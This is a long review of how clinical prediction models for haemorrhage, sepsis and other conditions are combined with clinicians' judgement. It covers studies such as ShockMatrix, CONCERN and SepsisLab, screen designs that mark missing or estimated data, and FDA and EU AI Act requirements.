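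A larger prospective study followed at eight French centres. Assistance Publique - Hôpitaux de Paris' *Prospective Validation of the SHOCKMATRIX Hemorrhage Predictive Model* registered an enrolment of 1,584, and the published analysis covers 1,292 patients, 170 of whom needed resuscitation. The reported likelihood ratios imply that the doctors and the model each identified about 71% of the patients who needed resuscitation and correctly ruled out 81% to 82% of the others. Combining the two identified 83% of the patients who needed resuscitation but correctly ruled out only 73% of the others.

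These figures fit a rule of preparing for haemorrhage if either the doctor or the model predicts it. Under that rule, the published results imply roughly the following breakdown, which also matches the reported agreement between doctor and model (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Who predicted a need for resuscitation | Patients, approximately | Share who needed it, approximately |
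|---|---|---|
| Both | 210 | 48% |
| Model only | 110 | 19% |
| Doctor only | 125 | 16% |
| Neither | 850 | 3% |

Compared with the doctors alone, the combined rule would have caught about 20 more bleeding patients and raised about 90 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if one missed patient is as bad as 16 false alarms. But any model can catch more patients with a lower threshold. In the registry data, lowering the threshold from 11% to 5% raised the share of bleeding patients the model caught to 90%, while at least a quarter of its alarms were still correct. To show that doctors improve on the model, the combined rule would have to catch more bleeding patients than the model alone at the same number of false alarms.

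Two features of the study could make the doctors' predictions look more accurate than they were. It analysed fewer than a quarter of the 5,550 potentially eligible patients, and those whose doctor had time to use the app may have been easier to judge. The outcome also included any transfusion in the resuscitation room, so a doctor who expected a haemorrhage could make the prediction correct by giving blood.

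*Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction* (Marsden, Perkins and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with 51 expert clinicians at two air ambulance sites in southern England. Both predicted trauma-induced coagulopathy, a failure of clotting after injury, which 26 of 135 patients developed. The model was a Bayesian network, which links causes and findings by probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.87 and the clinicians' was 0.83, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.33). With so few cases, the study could not rule out a meaningful advantage for either. However, the model's percentages were closer to the actual risks. A clinician who ranks patients well may still need help estimating how large their risk is. Clinicians who saw the model's output showed signs of improving, but the study was too early and too small to confirm this.

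An earlier comparison in Marsden's thesis had a similar result. When deciding whether to activate the major haemorrhage protocol, clinicians identified 86% of the relevant patients. A related model identified 96% at the same false-alarm rate, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

In a 2024 study of 2,484 critically ill patients at a Minneapolis emergency department, Sarah Knack and colleagues found that doctors identified sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, much better than standard scores did. Senior physicians rated each patient's chance of sepsis from 0 to 100 soon after the patient arrived. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a regression model and about 0.67 for standard scores such as SIRS and qSOFA. The standard scores did poorly because they count a few abnormal signs that many critically ill people have for other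 reasons. The outcome was a diagnosis of sepsis at discharge, which the first physician's opinion may have influenced.

So the result depends partly on what the doctors are compared with. The transfusion model in AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) had an AUROC of about 0.87 in external validation and outperformed the shock index and the first haemoglobin taken at hospital. The French and English studies suggest that it might still not outperform an experienced doctor.

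### Testing whether doctors add information

A doctor can be less accurate than a model and still have information that would improve the model's predictions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for such information and applies it to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut.

The standard tool there is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts about the patient, including haemoglobin, blood pressure and pulse. Alur and colleagues counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. They treated the decision to admit a patient as a prediction that one of these would happen.

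| Rule | Patients admitted | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have missed hardly any more patients than the doctors did, and sent more people home who didn't need a bed. By this comparison the score is arguably better. The test addresses a different question, which is whether doctors can tell apart patients whom the score cannot:

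1. Find pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' two decisions.
3. Count the wrong decisions across all the pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

Suppose two patients match on all nine facts, and the doctors admitted the one who went on to need a procedure and sent home the one who recovered. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If the doctors were using only the nine facts plus random variation, swaps between matching patients would improve decisions as often as they worsened them.

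Of 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the decisions would have made them worse in 42 and better in only two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, mostly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. If the doctors had no information beyond these nine facts, the chance of a result this lopsided would be below one in a thousand, so no model limited to those facts could capture everything the doctors used.

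The test detects extra information but doesn't measure how useful it is. That information may be a risk factor the score omits, rather than intuition. Blood-thinning drugs, for example, make severe bleeding more likely but are not in the score. Where the patient's medication is on record, a developer could add these drugs to the model.

The decision whether to admit a patient can also affect the outcome. A patient in hospital may have a procedure that she would not have had at home, where the bleeding might have stopped by itself. This would make the doctors' decisions look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited here because a different specialist decides on the procedure and the data include readmissions, but they acknowledge that their method does not account for such effects.

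The same test would work on the ShockMatrix data, which contain the model's nine inputs, the doctor's prediction and the outcome for each patient. Fewer patients would match exactly, because blood pressure and heart rate take many values. Pairing patients who are only similar would make the test less reliable.

### Entering the doctor's estimate as a feature

If doctors have extra information, the most direct way to use it is to ask for their opinion and give it a weight. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, has done this since 2000. It adds three points if the doctor considers an embolism at least as likely as any other diagnosis, as many as for visible signs of a clot in the leg and twice as many as for a heart rate above 100. In the two-level version, a total above four means that an embolism is likely, so the doctor's opinion and a heart rate above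 100 are enough to classify it as likely.

The doctor's judgement is almost never missing as a feature, because the doctor is always there to give it. The score also stays easy to read, and a colleague can see how much of the total is opinion. But two doctors may judge the same patient differently and reach totals on opposite sides of the cut-off.

### Letting experts edit a model

Experts can also correct a model before anyone uses it, if they can read it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example. An additive model had learned that people with pneumonia were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. Using it to decide who could safely go home would be dangerous.

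In an additive model, a developer can set the asthma term to zero or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Editing the term after training is better than training without asthma, because a model trained without it can learn the same pattern from related features, such as asthma drugs.

The edited model will probably look less accurate on old records, because the asthma patients in those records did well. AUROC therefore cannot show whether the edit was right, and the case for it depends on the clinicians' explanation of why these patients did well. Chen and colleagues made a safer edit when they corrected the heart rate curve by hand, because no patients had heart rates in the range they changed. When an edit contradicts data from many patients, a developer should ask for evidence that the expert's explanation is true and keep a record of the change.

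### Learning from what nurses do

Staff often act on a worry before they state it. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may check on them more often and add comments to the chart. Colleagues rarely read these comments, and an electronic record has no equivalent of the coloured note that a nurse could once put on the front of a paper chart. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* describes CONCERN, an early-warning system that looks in nurses' electronic records for patterns such as extra checks and comments, and turns them into a warning that doctors and other nurses can see.

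CONCERN's predictions come partly from the extra measurements that nurses choose to make, which is informative missingness in reverse. The system partly avoids the circularity of advising doctors on the basis of their own test orders, because it passes nurses' concern to people who may not share it yet.

In a randomised trial published in 2025, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues assigned 74 hospital wards in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. The trial covered about 60,900 hospital stays over a year. On the wards with CONCERN, patients' risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower, stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely.

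Unplanned transfers increased, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists reducing them among its aims. The increase makes sense if staff moved deteriorating patients sooner, which might also explain some of the fall in deaths.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of AUROCs because it concerns what happened to patients. But it compares the whole system with usual care, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the signal in nurses' behaviour and how much from a prominent warning that made teams talk to each other. An effect on deaths this large also needs to be replicated elsewhere. The signal depends on nurses being free to decide when to check a patient, so it would weaken if a hospital required hourly checks for everyone.

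### Keeping the two estimates apart

The fourth approach leaves the model unchanged and records the doctor's prediction alongside the model's. In *Predicting the need for massive transfusion*, trauma surgeons used a smartphone app to record whether they would activate the massive transfusion protocol. They then entered the model's inputs, saw its prediction and recorded the final decision. Recording the surgeon's opinion first matters because people who have seen a model's prediction may move towards it even when it is wrong.

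The surgeons activated the protocol for 36 of the 321 patients, and the app had rated 26 of those 36 as moderate or high probability. It gave the same rating to 27 of the other 285 patients. The surgeons' decisions and the app's ratings therefore conflicted for 37 patients (12%), few enough for a team to review each case again.

In ShockMatrix, when only the doctor or only the model predicted a haemorrhage, the patient's risk was five or six times as high as when neither did. This suggests that a second look could be worthwhile when the two disagree. A single blended percentage would hide that disagreement. Keeping the two predictions separate also produces the data that Alur's test needs, but the team must then decide how to handle a disagreement, with little time to do so when a patient is bleeding.

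### A tree shaped to how doctors decide

A developer can also copy how doctors make decisions without asking for their opinion. Lee Green and David Mehr did this in the 1990s at a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about 90% of patients with a suspected heart attack to the coronary care unit. They first gave the doctors a card of probabilities from a logistic regression. In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?* (1997), they reported that decisions were no better with the card than when it was withdrawn. The doctors seemed to have learned which signs mattered and no longer needed the numbers.

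The short tree that came out of this work asks up to three questions:

1. Does the heart tracing show a change in the ST segment (the part of the trace that shifts when heart muscle lacks blood)? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, an ordinary bed will do.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of a few other warning signs, such as a previous heart attack? If so, choose coronary care, and otherwise an ordinary bed.

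Any question in Green and Mehr's tree can end the process, so a patient with an ST change can be assigned without a history. The missingness-avoiding trees were trained to have this property, while Green and Mehr's tree got it from the order in which a doctor naturally asks questions. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who made the tree famous, reports that it caught more heart attacks than the regression, with fewer false alarms. However, the comparison used fewer than 100 patients, and the tree gives only a decision about where to send the patient, without a risk estimate that another doctor might want to weigh differently.

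### Inconsistency, bias and double counting

Every method that uses a clinician's judgement also inherits its faults. Alur and colleagues illustrate inconsistency with a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, in which judges gave longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. If a model uses a doctor's estimate as a feature, this sort of variation affects the prediction. Averaging independent estimates from several doctors would reduce it, but a resuscitation room seldom has several doctors available to provide them.

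Averaging does not remove a bias that the doctors share. In 2016 Kelly Hoffman and colleagues found that about half of a sample of white American medical students and junior doctors held at least one false belief about biological differences between Black and white people, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who held more of these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. A score that included these doctors' ratings of how ill a patient seemed would have the same bias. CONCERN could also be biased if nurses checked some groups of patients less often than others who were equally ill.

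The training data can contain the same faults when the outcome is a clinical decision, such as a transfusion. In *Enhancing the clinical relevance of haemorrhage prediction models in trauma*, Tandle, Wohlgemut and colleagues criticise the usual definition of massive transfusion, ten units of red cells, as arbitrary. Adding a doctor's opinion to a model trained on earlier doctors' transfusion decisions may only reinforce those doctors' habits.

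A clinician who adjusts a model's prediction can count the same evidence twice without noticing. Suppose a model gives a patient a high risk because her blood pressure is low and her pulse is fast. Her doctor sees the estimate, thinks she looks like she is in shock, and raises it. If that impression comes mainly from the same blood pressure and pulse, the doctor has counted them twice.

The ShockMatrix results show how large this error could be. Before any prediction, a patient's chance of needing resuscitation was 13%. If the doctor's and the model's predictions were independent evidence, positive predictions from both would raise it to about 69%. In the breakdown above, only about 48% of the patients with positive predictions from both needed resuscitation, because the doctor and the model used much of the same information.

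The Wells score largely avoids this problem because its developers fitted the doctor's opinion together with the other features, so the three points given for that opinion reflect what it adds to those features on average. A doctor who adjusts a finished prediction has no such correction. The safest reason to adjust a prediction is therefore a finding that the model never received, and doctors need to see the model's inputs to identify such findings.

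## Designing the screen around the steps of a diagnosis

Doctors can only notice what a model has left out if the screen shows them what it used, and this helps most while they can still order another test. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, divide a diagnosis into four steps, which matched what clinicians told them in interviews:

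1. Form hypotheses from the vital signs, the record and an examination.
2. Gather data, mostly by ordering tests for the most promising hypotheses.
3. Test the hypotheses against the results.
4. Decide whether to treat, gather more data or wait.

Most prediction models estimate a risk that informs the final decision, but a missing value matters earlier, while the doctor is choosing what to measure.

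In 2019, Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine about what they would want from a model. The clinicians wanted to know which features had driven a prediction and how certain it was, in addition to the risk itself. They saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. Zhang and colleagues later went further by studying a tool that clinicians already had but did not use.

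### Why six clinicians ignored a sepsis alert

Sepsis can kill within hours, but a blood culture, the standard test for the infection behind it, takes at least eight hours, so doctors have to decide on treatment before they have the result. The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used American electronic health record system, calculates a risk score from the patient's recorded data and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

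Zhang and colleagues interviewed five doctors and a nurse from one hospital that used the alert. The six had four to 17 years of experience. All of them ignored the alert, for four main reasons.

The sepsis score came too late, and one emergency doctor said that relying on it would put the department three to four hours behind its own diagnoses. When a patient first arrives, many vital signs and test results do not exist yet or have not been entered, so the score probably stayed low until the record filled up. By then the doctor had often diagnosed sepsis, ordered tests and started antibiotics.

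The alert was often wrong. Zhang and colleagues give it a "sensitivity threshold" of 13% and a false positive rate of 87%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are probably the shares of alerts that were right and wrong. One interviewee called the score inaccurate most of the time, though another is quoted as saying it was usually correct. Hospital policy still required staff to respond to every alert. They could silence it for 15 or 30 minutes, after which it went off again. One doctor pointed out that emergency physicians already face more than 20 interruptions an hour.

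An explanation does little good if it takes too many clicks to find. None of the six users could interpret the score, and only one knew that the software had a screen showing how much each factor had contributed.

Finally, the score came with no suggested next step. One clinician doubted that a score of 10% or 90% would change the decision, but would have welcomed a simple prompt to consider sepsis. Others wanted help choosing which tests to order.

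Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alert's underlying problem is that it competes with doctors over the final decision. They may be right, but doctors would dislike any alert that came late and raised false alarms. Three of the six interviewees asked for an earlier prediction, so they might have accepted a timely, accurate score even if it only addressed the final decision. Interviews with six people cannot distinguish between these explanations.

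### A prototype that suggests which test to order

Zhang and colleagues drew five design strategies from the interviews:

- predict the risk over the coming hours
- make the explanation easy to find
- suggest something the clinician can do
- show the uncertainty as well as the risk
- support the earlier steps of the diagnosis and leave the final decision to the clinician

They built these into a prototype called SepsisLab. Its main graph shows the patient's past risk as a solid line and the predicted risk as a dashed line, with a grey band for the uncertainty. A bar chart above the graph shows up to five missing laboratory tests, ranked by how much each is expected to narrow the band. If the clinician clicks on a test, a red line and band show how the prediction might look once the result is back.

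The software ranks the tests as follows:

1. Assume that the missing values follow a normal distribution, and estimate their averages and how they vary together from past patients.
2. Draw many sets of plausible values for everything that is missing, and run the model on each set. The standard deviation of the resulting risks is the current uncertainty, U.
3. Take one missing test, i, and draw 500 possible results for it. For each result, hold that value fixed, redraw the other missing values and measure how much the risks still vary.
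4. Average these 500 figures to get Uᵢ, the uncertainty that would be expected to remain after the test.
5. Repeat this for every missing test, and put the one with the largest reduction, U − Uᵢ, at the top.

Suppose a patient's predicted risks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If knowing the lactate would reduce it to 8 points on average and knowing the white cell count would reduce it to 17, lactate ranks first. The clinician can also select both tests to see their combined effect, which matters because two closely related tests may reduce the standard deviation little more than one would.

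The ranking ignores how long a test takes, what it costs and whether it could hurt the patient. It also treats all uncertainty as equally important. Suppose a doctor would treat at any risk above 20%. A test that would narrow the estimated risk from 60–95% to 75–80% would rank highly but wouldn't affect the decision to treat. A test that might move the estimate from 25% to 15% could rank lower, even though it could change that decision. A better ranking for a busy emergency department would start with quick tests that could move the estimate across the treatment threshold.

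SepsisLab uses a different calculation to decide whether to recommend more tests at all. It takes the predicted risk p and calculates its entropy:

e = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If the entropy e is above a set limit, the software recommends more tests. With natural logarithms, entropy peaks at 0.69 when the risk is 50% and falls to 0.33 when the risk is 10% or 90%. It measures how close the risk is to 50%, regardless of how complete the data are. The software could therefore recommend more tests for a patient who has all their results and a risk of 50%, but none for a new patient with no results and a predicted risk of 5%. The spread of risks from step 2 would be a better trigger because it depends on which data are missing.

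### A neural network behind the screen

SepsisLab predicts with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a patient's measurements in the order they were taken. No clinician could follow its calculation. Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking with this network and three other models on American intensive care records. They hid all the laboratory results, then revealed only the 9.6% that the ranking selected. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

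| Laboratory results revealed | LSTM | Gradient-boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The selected 9.6% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

A few well-chosen tests improved every model's predictions nearly as much as the full set did. The ranking uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it would also work with a points score. A screen that fits the steps of a diagnosis therefore does not require an interpretable model. Using one here would have reduced accuracy, since the network with no laboratory results did as well as the regression with all of them.

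However, the ranking could only be tried on tests that doctors had already ordered, because the old records contain no others. It may do less well when applied to every test a hospital offers. Clinicians also cannot check whether the network uses a result sensibly. They can see that lactate would narrow the band, but not whether the network has learned something misleading about lactate, as the pneumonia model did about asthma.

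SepsisLab also only partly meets the requirement to base predictions on measured values. The network can run on whatever measurements are available, but the uncertainty band and the ranking both depend on imputed values.

### The same six clinicians try it

Zhang and colleagues then showed the prototype to the same six clinicians. In sessions of about 30 minutes, each clinician thought aloud while exploring the records of ten past patients, five of whom had developed sepsis. All six liked the test recommendations and the graph of future risk. Some said that the tool felt less like a competitor because it left the decision to them. One worried about information overload and suggested showing the information in stages.

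This is weak evidence that the design works. The six were judging a prototype that responded to their own complaints, and some had joined the study through the researchers' colleagues. They did not use it to treat patients, and it was not connected to the hospital's records. Nobody measured whether it helped them diagnose sepsis sooner or more accurately.

Their enthusiasm also points to a risk. One doctor said of the recommended tests, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." If doctors order tests because a model is uncertain, patients may have blood taken for results that would not change their treatment. Missingness-avoiding models are meant to spare patients such tests, so the two designs conflict.

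### What clinicians asked of newer tools

Clinicians in later studies also wanted a suggested next step. In 2025, Wu, Vera and colleagues, in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina a mock-up that displayed the risk that a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus. Only four were physicians, and the others included pharmacists, nurses and social workers. One participant said, "I don't need a risk assessment," because the amount of virus in the patient's blood already showed the risk. This participant wanted to know what to do about it.

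Most participants looked first at the two measurements they normally use, viral load and CD4 immune cell count. They also considered facts the model did not have, especially whether the patient had somewhere to live, since a homeless patient may have nowhere to receive medication. If much of the risk came from a problem such as transport or housing, they could try to fix that first. Some wanted a detailed breakdown of the risk, but one would look at an explanation only when the prediction disagreed with their own judgement.

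The clinic's staff also had trouble with dates. The graph numbered the visits instead of dating them, and one participant asked when an entry about drug use had been recorded. A value can be real but years out of date, and staff can't tell this from a screen that shows only the value. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction also lacked a time period. The model was not running during the sessions, and the three patients' risk levels were illustrative, so the study shows what staff wanted but not how they would respond to real predictions.

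In interviews published in 2025, researchers at a children's hospital in Toronto found a similar interest in what clinicians could change. They presented 15 clinicians and a machine-learning specialist with an invented case of a four-month-old with a serious genetic condition who was on a ventilator. A simulated model gave the child a 60% chance of managing for 48 hours without the breathing tube. Nearly all participants found the prediction reasonable but decided to leave the tube in, because they could do more to improve the child's chances first. They wanted the screen to separate the factors they could act on from those they could not.

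The participants also saw seven charts about the model, two of which contradicted each other on how much the genetic condition mattered. Many did not notice the contradiction, and once they knew about it, some assumed there must be a reason for it, while others trusted the model less. Participants also couldn't tell whether a highlighted feature counted towards the 60% chance of success or the 40% chance of failure. Designers can fix this by labelling the direction of each feature's effect.

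### A working system compared with a plain record

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* describes a test of AICare, a working system that predicts a patient's risk with a neural network. AICare shows how the risk has changed from visit to visit, lists the features that contributed most, and adds a short summary written by a language model. It fills missing values with the patient's last value or the median. In the test, 16 clinicians each assessed five past patients with AICare and five with a static summary of the same data. About half used AICare first, so that practice would not favour either condition.

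| Measure | Clinicians | Static summary | AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Patients placed in the correct risk group | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Seconds per patient | 12 | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |

The clinicians found the work easier and felt more confident with AICare, but chance could easily explain the differences in accuracy and time. Greater confidence is only good if accuracy rises with it, and this study was too small to show whether it did. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among three junior ones. With so few clinicians and only five patients per condition, this is not enough evidence to conclude that AICare helps senior clinicians and harms junior ones.

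In screen recordings of 12 clinicians using AICare, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk graph an average of about 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and more often compared past trends with current values. The researchers interpret this as experts checking the model while beginners rely on it. But only three of the 12 were juniors, and frequent inspection could also mean that the graph was hard to read. Several participants called it messy or overwhelming when it showed many features at once, and AICare scored only 64 out of 100 for usability.

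AICare combines a prediction, a graph, a list and a written summary, so the study cannot show which of them reduced the workload. The clinicians still wanted more help with gathering data, such as suggestions for specific follow-up tests.

### Marking what is measured, estimated or absent

A single "missing" label would hide differences that affect what a clinician should do. For a trauma patient, a screen could distinguish six kinds of information:

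| Status | What the screen might show | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|
| Measured now | Systolic pressure 85, two minutes ago | Rely on it, unless it looks wrong |
| Measured earlier | Lactate 3.1, 50 minutes ago | Consider repeating it |
| Pending | Haemoglobin sent, due in ten minutes | Decide whether to wait |
| Not ordered | No clotting test ordered | Order it if it matters |
| Estimated | Haemoglobin about 11.4 (7.8 to 15.0), from blood pressure | Compare it with the patient's appearance |
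| Not used by the model | Skin colour, confusion | Take it into account separately |

The screen includes dates because of the complaints from the HIV clinic, and the last row because clinicians pointed out information that models do not have. A missing value should never appear as zero. If the screen shows an estimate, it should appear next to "pending" or "not ordered" rather than replace it, because a clinician may otherwise think that a result has come back.

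The screen should also show how much the prediction depends on the estimate. In the invented model of haemorrhagic shock, the patient with a pressure of 85 and a pulse of 120 has a risk of 62% if the software enters the estimated haemoglobin of 11.4. Deleting the haemoglobin term from the formula gives 43%, but that is the risk for an assumed haemoglobin of 13, not the risk when haemoglobin is unknown. Leaving a term out of the regression by Hamada and colleagues also amounts to assuming a value.

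A prediction that uses no haemoglobin value at all has to come from a model fitted only to the other features. If the invented figures were correct and the pulse carried no further information about haemoglobin, that model would give about 60%. This is close to 62% because both predictions use the same measurements. Displaying them together would show a clinician that the estimate has added almost nothing.

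The software could also report which haemoglobin result would change the decision. If the team calls for blood at a risk above 50%, the log-odds have to be above zero:

−0.3 + 0.5 × (13 − haemoglobin) > 0

This is true for any haemoglobin below 12.4, so the screen could read "above 50% if haemoglobin is under 12.4". For a team that calls for blood at 20%, the cutoff is 15.2. Few bleeding patients would exceed that, so the team has little reason to wait for the haemoglobin result.

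This display uses only measured values. The clinician only has to judge whether haemoglobin is low, which the physicians in Taiwan did more reliably than estimating its exact value. But if two values are missing, the cut-off for each depends on the other, and the display soon becomes hard to read. This display and the six labels are proposals that none of the studies above tested.

### How QRISK3 handles blanks

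British general practitioners use the QRISK3 calculator to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Users can leave some fields blank, including cholesterol, blood pressure, height and weight. The calculator then substitutes a typical value based on facts such as the patient's age and sex, and adds a note that it used estimated data because some information was missing.

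The note meets the basic requirement to disclose an estimate, but the result is a single percentage with no range. English guidelines recommend offering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at a risk of 10% or more. A patient with a blank cholesterol field and a result of 9% could be on either side of that threshold, and the calculator does not show how likely the patient is to be above it.

Estimated values for missing data do less harm when doctors use the result to decide whom to test. The same guidelines advise practices to use information already on file to find people who may be at high risk, then invite them for a full assessment. The Utrecht clinicians also preferred to use estimated values this way.

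### When to decline to predict

Some predictions are too uncertain to be worth showing. Software can decline to predict for three different reasons, and clinicians need to know which one applies:

- An essential input is missing. A trauma model might require a blood pressure and a pulse, for example.
- The plausible risks fall on both sides of the treatment threshold, so the available data cannot settle the decision.
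- The patient is unlike those in the training data. QRISK3, for instance, covers only people aged 25 to 84.

A fixed list of essential inputs is the easiest rule to understand, but it doesn't account for how much a value matters for a particular patient. Checking the range of plausible risks does, but it depends on a sound imputation method.

Withholding a prediction can be unsafe. A model that required a blood pressure reading would have given no prediction for the Korean trauma patients who had none on record, most of whom needed massive transfusion, and a busy team might take an empty screen as reassurance. The screen should therefore show that the software has not assessed the patient, why it has not, and which measurement would allow a prediction. In an emergency, the team should follow its usual protocol without waiting for the software.

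Declining to predict can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 15 of 100 patients are bleeding, and the model declines to predict for 20 patients, including ten of those 15. If it correctly identifies the other five, its developer could report that it caught every bleeding patient it assessed, even though it caught only a third of all bleeding patients. Developers should therefore report how often a model declines, what happened to those patients, and how the model performs when they are included.

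### What American and European rules require

Under a 2016 US law, decision support software does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

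The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in nonbinding guidance. It replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A minor correction followed on 29 January. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that software show what is known and unknown about a patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. In one example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The guidance also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the details that matter most to the decision first.

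This advice explains how software can avoid regulation as a device, which emergency software generally can't do. The FDA considers clinicians making urgent decisions unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions fails the fourth criterion. The agency lists sepsis alerts as devices, and a tool like SepsisLab or a model for haemorrhagic shock would almost certainly be one too. Their developers must meet separate requirements for devices, which the guidance does not set out. The recommendation to disclose missing inputs is therefore not directly aimed at emergency software, whose users most often lack test results, although its developers could still follow it.

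The boundary is also unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from another law firm, notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical, though the examples give some indication. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

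The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this group. Developers must make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and provide instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or override its output. A doctor can hardly interpret a predicted risk properly without knowing that one of its main inputs was estimated rather than measured, although the Act does not specifically require a screen to mark missing or imputed values.

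An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for medical devices and until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring. That list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the developer of a trauma tool would need to check whether the earlier date applies.

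## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

American and European rules both rest on the idea that clinicians will make better use of a prediction if they can see the basis for it. Researchers can test this by giving some clinicians only a prediction and others the same prediction with an explanation. Most of these experiments have used post-hoc explanations of complicated models. Many measured whether clinicians trusted or accepted a prediction, which does not show whether they made the right decision.

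### Appropriate reliance and weight of advice

Appropriate reliance means following a model's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. Agreement with the model is a poor measure of this, because a clinician who copies every prediction, including the wrong ones, agrees with the model perfectly.

In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed patients for disease of the voice box before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose because the model was right for 71% of patients.

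The clinicians initially disagreed with the model in 429 assessments. They switched to its answer in 39% of the cases where it was right and 30% of those where it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. A useful explanation would widen this gap. The clinicians relied on the model appropriately, switching when it was right or not switching when it was wrong, in 226 of the 429 assessments (53%).

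When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% risk of haemorrhage, sees a model predict 50%, and settles on 35%. The doctor has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points towards the model's prediction, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. A high weight is desirable only if the advice was better than the doctor's first estimate.

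Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measure appropriate reliance in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. For each case, they check whether the clinician moved towards the model's estimate, and whether that estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first one. Reliance is appropriate if both are true or neither is. Moving towards a worse estimate is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a better one is under-reliance. The measure doesn't account for how far the clinician moved, so a move from 20% to 21% counts the same as a move from 20% to 50%.

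### A transfusion prediction in clinical terms

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a model's advice. The advice was either a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice most readily when it included the clinical explanation.

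The effect varied by department. Among emergency doctors, the average weight of advice was 0.43 with the result alone, 0.69 with the chart added and 0.83 with the clinical explanation added too. In surgical departments the figures were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, differences that could be due to chance.

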